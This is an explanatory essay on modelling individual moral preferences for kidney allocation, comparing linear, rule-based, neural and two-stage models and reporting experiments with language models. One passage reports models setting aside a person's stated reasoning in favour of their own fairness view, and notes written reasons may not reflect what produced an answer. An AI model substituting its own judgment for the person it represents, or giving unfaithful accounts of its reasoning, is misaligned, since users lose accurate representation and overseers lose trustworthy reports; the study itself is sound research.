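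Four participants worried about errors. Better systems could reduce these, but some distrust would probably remain. *People are skeptical of AI's role in moral decision-making, study finds* (Shryock, 2025) reports on research in which people preferred human moral advisers to AI ones even when the advice was the same.

P8's objection was about reasoning: "They don't have my thought process." Keswani and colleagues cite this in support of their goal of process alignment. P8 is an awkward example, though, because P8 changed sides on dependents and followed no strategy the researchers could identify. To build a model P8 would trust, a developer would first have to work out with P8 what that thought process is.

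## Where do standard AI preference models fall short?

Even someone with a settled way of deciding can be hard to model, because every type of model assumes that people's decisions take a certain form. Keswani and colleagues compare their participants' explanations with the models researchers commonly use for moral choices: linear models, decision rules, and flexible models such as neural networks. They argue that these models have the wrong form, and later experiments give some idea of how much this matters.

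### Linear models

A linear model gives every dependent the same weight, so it can't fit people like P18, who gave weight to a first dependent but none to a second.

The invented weights from earlier were 0.1 per year of life gained and 0.5 per dependent. Patient A would gain 17 years and has two dependents, while patient B would gain 20 years and has one. Someone who cares whether a patient has dependents, but not how many, chooses B for the extra three years. The model scores A higher by 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 and predicts a 55% chance that this person chooses A. A weight below 0.3 per dependent would correct this prediction but undervalue the first dependent, which this person may care about a great deal.

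Linear models also have trouble with feature interactions. Participants P2 and P11 counted child dependents only if the children, or the patient, were young. But in a linear model, a dependent adds the same amount to a patient's score whether the patient is 30 or 70.

Both problems are easy to fix by changing the features. A researcher can replace the number of dependents with a feature that equals 1 if the patient has any dependents and 0 otherwise. A's lead on dependents then disappears, the total becomes −0.3, and the model favours B with a probability of 57%. For the interaction, the researcher can add a feature that equals the number of dependents if the patient is young and 0 otherwise. The model still adds up weighted features after these changes, so the objection applies to weighted sums of the raw facts and can be met by choosing the features well.

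But the researcher has to know which change to make to the model, and the right change differs from person to person. A yes-or-no feature for having children suits P18 but not someone who thinks three children count for more than one, and P7 needs a cutoff at five years of waiting. Including every possible change in everyone's model isn't practical. Six features form 15 pairs, so adding one interaction term per pair raises the number of weights from 6 to 21, before any cutoffs, and the researcher has to estimate them all from one person's answers. Linear models let people differ only in their weights, but the interviewees also differed in how they interpreted each feature and how they combined the features.

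Keswani and colleagues also criticise models that use only the differences between patients, since a difference of one dependent can mean one against none or two against one. In an earlier test, Boerstler and colleagues added each patient's raw values to their model of survey answers, and the fit hardly changed. But the test doesn't tell us whether people use cutoffs, such as counting only whether a patient has any dependents, because the model was a linear equation, which can't represent a cutoff even with the raw values in it. If someone favours whichever patient has a dependent, equally strongly on either side, the equation must give A's dependents a weight of +w and B's a weight of −w. When A has two dependents and B has one, the score is then 2w − w = w, the same as for one against none, even though this person would favour neither patient.

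### Decision rules and black boxes

If-then rules can easily represent cutoffs. For example, the rule "If only one patient has dependents, choose that patient; otherwise choose whoever gains more years" almost completely describes one way of deciding.

Keswani and colleagues worry that covering every moral situation would take too many rules to be practical, and that both the rules and their cutoffs would have to differ from person to person. The first worry seems overstated for a task this narrow. The five features in Boerstler and colleagues' second study allow millions of comparisons, but a short list of rules with a tie-breaker at the end covers all of them. The second problem is harder, because somebody has to find out each person's rules, just as somebody had to find the right way to recode dependents.

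Researchers favour lists of rules or weights in moral domains partly because people can read them. But a readable model can still describe someone wrongly. The linear model above treats a second dependent as worth five years of life, while P18 would presumably say a second dependent is worth nothing. A list of weights is also a fixed explanation, whereas people usually justify their decisions through discussion in which each can respond to the other.

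Neural networks and random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, do not require the researcher to choose a form in advance. With enough answers, they can learn a cutoff or an interaction that nobody specified. But the pattern they learn is spread across many numbers or trees, where the person can't check it. Software can generate an explanation afterwards, but Keswani and colleagues doubt that this would earn people's trust, because a neural network would still process information differently from humans.

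### Learning each person's rules

Cousins and colleagues, who include five of the six authors of the interview study, tried to get both flexibility and readability by learning the recodings from each person's choices. Their model works in two stages. It first converts each feature value into points using a learned rule, and then combines the points to compare the patients. With the Bradley-Terry formula as the second stage, this gives:

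log[P(A)/P(B)] = the sum, over all features, of (points for A's value − points for B's value)

A linear model's points must rise in equal steps, but this model could assign 0, 0.8 and 0.8 points to zero, one and two dependents. The points for one feature can also depend on the value of another, so years of life might earn points only when a patient has no dependents. In the experiments on real choices, the researchers allowed one controlling feature per person and chose it by testing each candidate feature on held-back answers. They also required the points for each feature to only rise or only fall as its value increased, so the model could not represent a preference for normal weight over both underweight and obesity.

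They derive this form from assumptions about choice:

- Swapping the order of the two patients does not change who is chosen.
- The probabilities of choosing A over B and B over C are enough to work out the probability of choosing A over C.
- The effect of changing two features together follows from the effects of changing each one alone, unless one of them is the controlling feature.

With one further technical condition, these assumptions mean that each patient has a single score, which is a sum of points. This excludes some of what the interviewees described, such as ignoring small differences. Suppose a person ignores every two-year gap in waiting time but cares about a six-year one. To match the first preference, waits of one, three, five and seven years must all earn the same points, but then the six-year gap between one and seven doesn't affect the score either. Cousins and colleagues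 accept that real choices sometimes break their assumptions, and describe their model as closer to the process a person would ideally follow.

They tested it on the two surveys by Boerstler and colleagues, fitting a separate model to each person. Study One had 15 people, who gave an average of 383 usable answers each, and Study Two had 40, who gave an average of 330. The researchers used 70% of each person's answers to fit the model and the rest to test it. They compared it with several other methods, including logistic regression, which here is the same as the linear Bradley-Terry formula.

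They also wrote five artificial deciders, simple programs that choose between patients using rules from the interviews. One gives a point each for the larger gain in years, having any dependents, and waiting more than six years, then adds random error. The table shows how many test choices each type of model predicted correctly, on average.

| Model | Study One | Study Two | Artificial deciders |
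|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |
| Random forest | 86% | 85% | 87% |
| Neural network | 89% | 86% | 87% |
| Two-stage model | 90% | 90% | 89% |

On real choices, the two-stage model was as accurate as logistic regression in Study One and one percentage point more accurate in Study Two, where each model's standard deviation was five points. A second version of the two-stage model was no more accurate than logistic regression. The neural networks and random forests were slightly less accurate, so replacing a readable model with one of them would not have improved accuracy on these surveys.

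The two-stage model mostly added explanation, as with the survey participant described earlier. A person could look at a chart of the points in their own model and say whether it seems right. Cousins and colleagues still need to test whether people understand and trust such charts.

No model could easily have scored much higher than the others on this test. The researchers removed the six repeated pairs, including the ones chosen to be difficult, and mostly used random pairs. In many random pairs, almost any sensible rule favours the same patient. People are also inconsistent, so even a model that always gave each person's usual answer would have been right only about 93% of the time on the repeated pairs in Study Two. A tie in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that people add up fixed weights. The remaining errors may also matter even if they are few, because a model that misses a cutoff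 will keep making the same mistake about the same kind of patient.

The four-point lead on the artificial deciders shows that the method can find cutoffs when they exist. It can't show that people use cutoffs, because the researchers wrote them into the programs. The two-stage model also had no lead on the one program that simply counted how many features favoured each patient. This makes sense, because the model scores each patient separately, but which patient is ahead on a feature depends on both patients.

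### Do language models change the picture?

Large language models can read a description of two patients and choose one without anyone specifying weights or rules. Dickerson and colleagues gave nine models 14 pairs that people had already judged, and repeated this 60 times with each model. When patients differed only in age or drinking, the models mostly agreed with the human majority. They agreed less about dependents, and Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to choose the patient with fewer.

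The models' answers also varied less than people's. About 17% of human answers went against the most common human choice. For the eight models with reported figures, between 0.2% and 6% of answers went against that model's own most common choice. A model could score near zero on this measure and still disagree with most people. The percentages also compare a crowd with a single model answering repeatedly, and one person answering repeatedly would vary less than a crowd. Dickerson and colleagues defend the comparison because organisations often put all their questions to one model, which would replace the variety of human views with a single view.

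On the 28 pairs from Freedman and colleagues' survey, two DeepSeek models consistently chose the younger patient, regardless of the patients' health or drinking, while Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash consistently chose the lighter drinker. Dickerson and colleagues contrast this rigidity with the more flexible trade-offs in the human data. But those data average many people's choices. People who each settle hard cases by one prominent feature, as some interviewees did, would look flexible as a group if they relied on different features.

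Fine-tuning, or training a model further on new examples, partly improved the models' predictions. The researchers fine-tuned four open models on 3,960 choices by 132 people and tested them on other choices by the same people. Accuracy rose from 54–58% to 69–77%, while a simple decision tree trained on the same choices reached 78%. When a coin flip was an option, the fine-tuned models began to use it, but over 60% of their coin flips were on pairs where the person had picked a patient. They also missed more than 75% of the cases where the person flipped a coin.

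Language models did worse at imitating individuals. Dickerson and colleagues showed them 20 of one person's choices and asked them to predict the next 20. Accuracy was between 51% and 64%, and for most models the examples made little difference. A decision tree fitted to the same 20 choices got 77% right, and a small neural network got 82%. The choices contained enough information to predict the person fairly well, but the language models did not use it well.

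Those models are now old. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) tested 12 newer ones, some both with and without extended reasoning. In their kidney cases, one of two patients had a history of heavy drinking, smoking or drug use. People and models gave almost identical ratings of that patient's responsibility for the behaviour, 4.42 and 4.43 out of 5. Yet 67.6% of people gave the kidney to the other patient, compared with 9.4% of answers from reasoning models and 24.7% from the other models. Most models chose random allocation instead. They also rated allocating a kidney by past behaviour as more unfair than people did.

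This complicates the earlier finding that language models rarely flip a coin. Hosseini and colleagues tried the wording "flip a coin", and the models still preferred chance. They think the cases explain the difference, because their two patients differed only in a behaviour that the models did not count against either patient.

Models that had rated the patient highly responsible usually mentioned this in their reasoning text but set it aside for the sake of fairness. Many people would respect that position, and some human participants also chose to randomise, but it would misrepresent someone like P8, who thought past behaviour should count. Process alignment requires a model to use the reasons of the person it represents, and stating other reasons clearly isn't enough. A model's written reasons may also differ from whatever produced its answer, as people's can.

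Neither study gave the models a person's own account of how they decide. Interviews could supply one, and they describe a person much more fully than twenty unexplained choices do. Hosseini and colleagues cite 2024 work by Joon Sung Park and others that bases simulated participants on interview transcripts.

### Better questions, and one policy for everyone

Keswani and colleagues also want to use people's explanations. Interviews cost more than surveys, so they suggest keeping the survey and adding a short interview with each participant. The interview could show which features a person ignores and where their cutoffs lie, so the modeller would not have to search through every possible recoding.

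Keswani and colleagues also suggest hybrid models. For people who award points, a model could combine weights with rules such as cutoffs. For people who mainly follow rules, it could apply those rules first and use a linear model only when the rules don't settle the choice.

Another suggestion is to ask people to fill in a missing value that would make two patients equal. Suppose patient B would gain 20 years and has no dependents, while patient A has one. Someone who says A would need to gain 15 years values the first dependent at five years of life. If they then say 20 years when A has two dependents and B, who would still gain 20 years, has one, they give the second dependent no weight. These two answers reveal a cutoff that a survey might need dozens of choices to detect. But earlier research found that such answers can conflict with people's choices, so researchers would need to compare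 the two.

A kidney allocation system needs one policy, so someone has to combine the individual models. If those models are wrong, the combined one will be too. But even a perfect model of each person would leave a problem, as these three invented patients show.

| Patient | Years of life gained | Years waiting | Dependents |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 20 | 1 | 1 |
| Y | 15 | 7 | 0 |
| Z | 10 | 4 | 2 |

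Suppose three people rank patients X, Y and Z for a kidney, one by years of life, another by waiting time and the third by dependents. Each person's ranking is consistent, but majorities of two to one could still prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X (Condorcet's paradox). Adding up scores instead of votes avoids this cycle, but then someone has to decide how many points on one person's scale equal a point on another's.

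Large numbers don't remove the difficulty either. Boerstler and colleagues point out that pooling answers can hide individual wavering and drown out minority views.

For policies that affect everyone, Keswani and colleagues suggest citizens' assemblies, in which a selected group of people discuss an issue and try to agree on a policy. Members could argue about whether a second dependent should count, instead of having a formula average their answers. Before settling on a rule, they would also hear objections, such as that it is unfair to people without children. If they still disagree, they will have to vote, and the vote could produce the same circular result.
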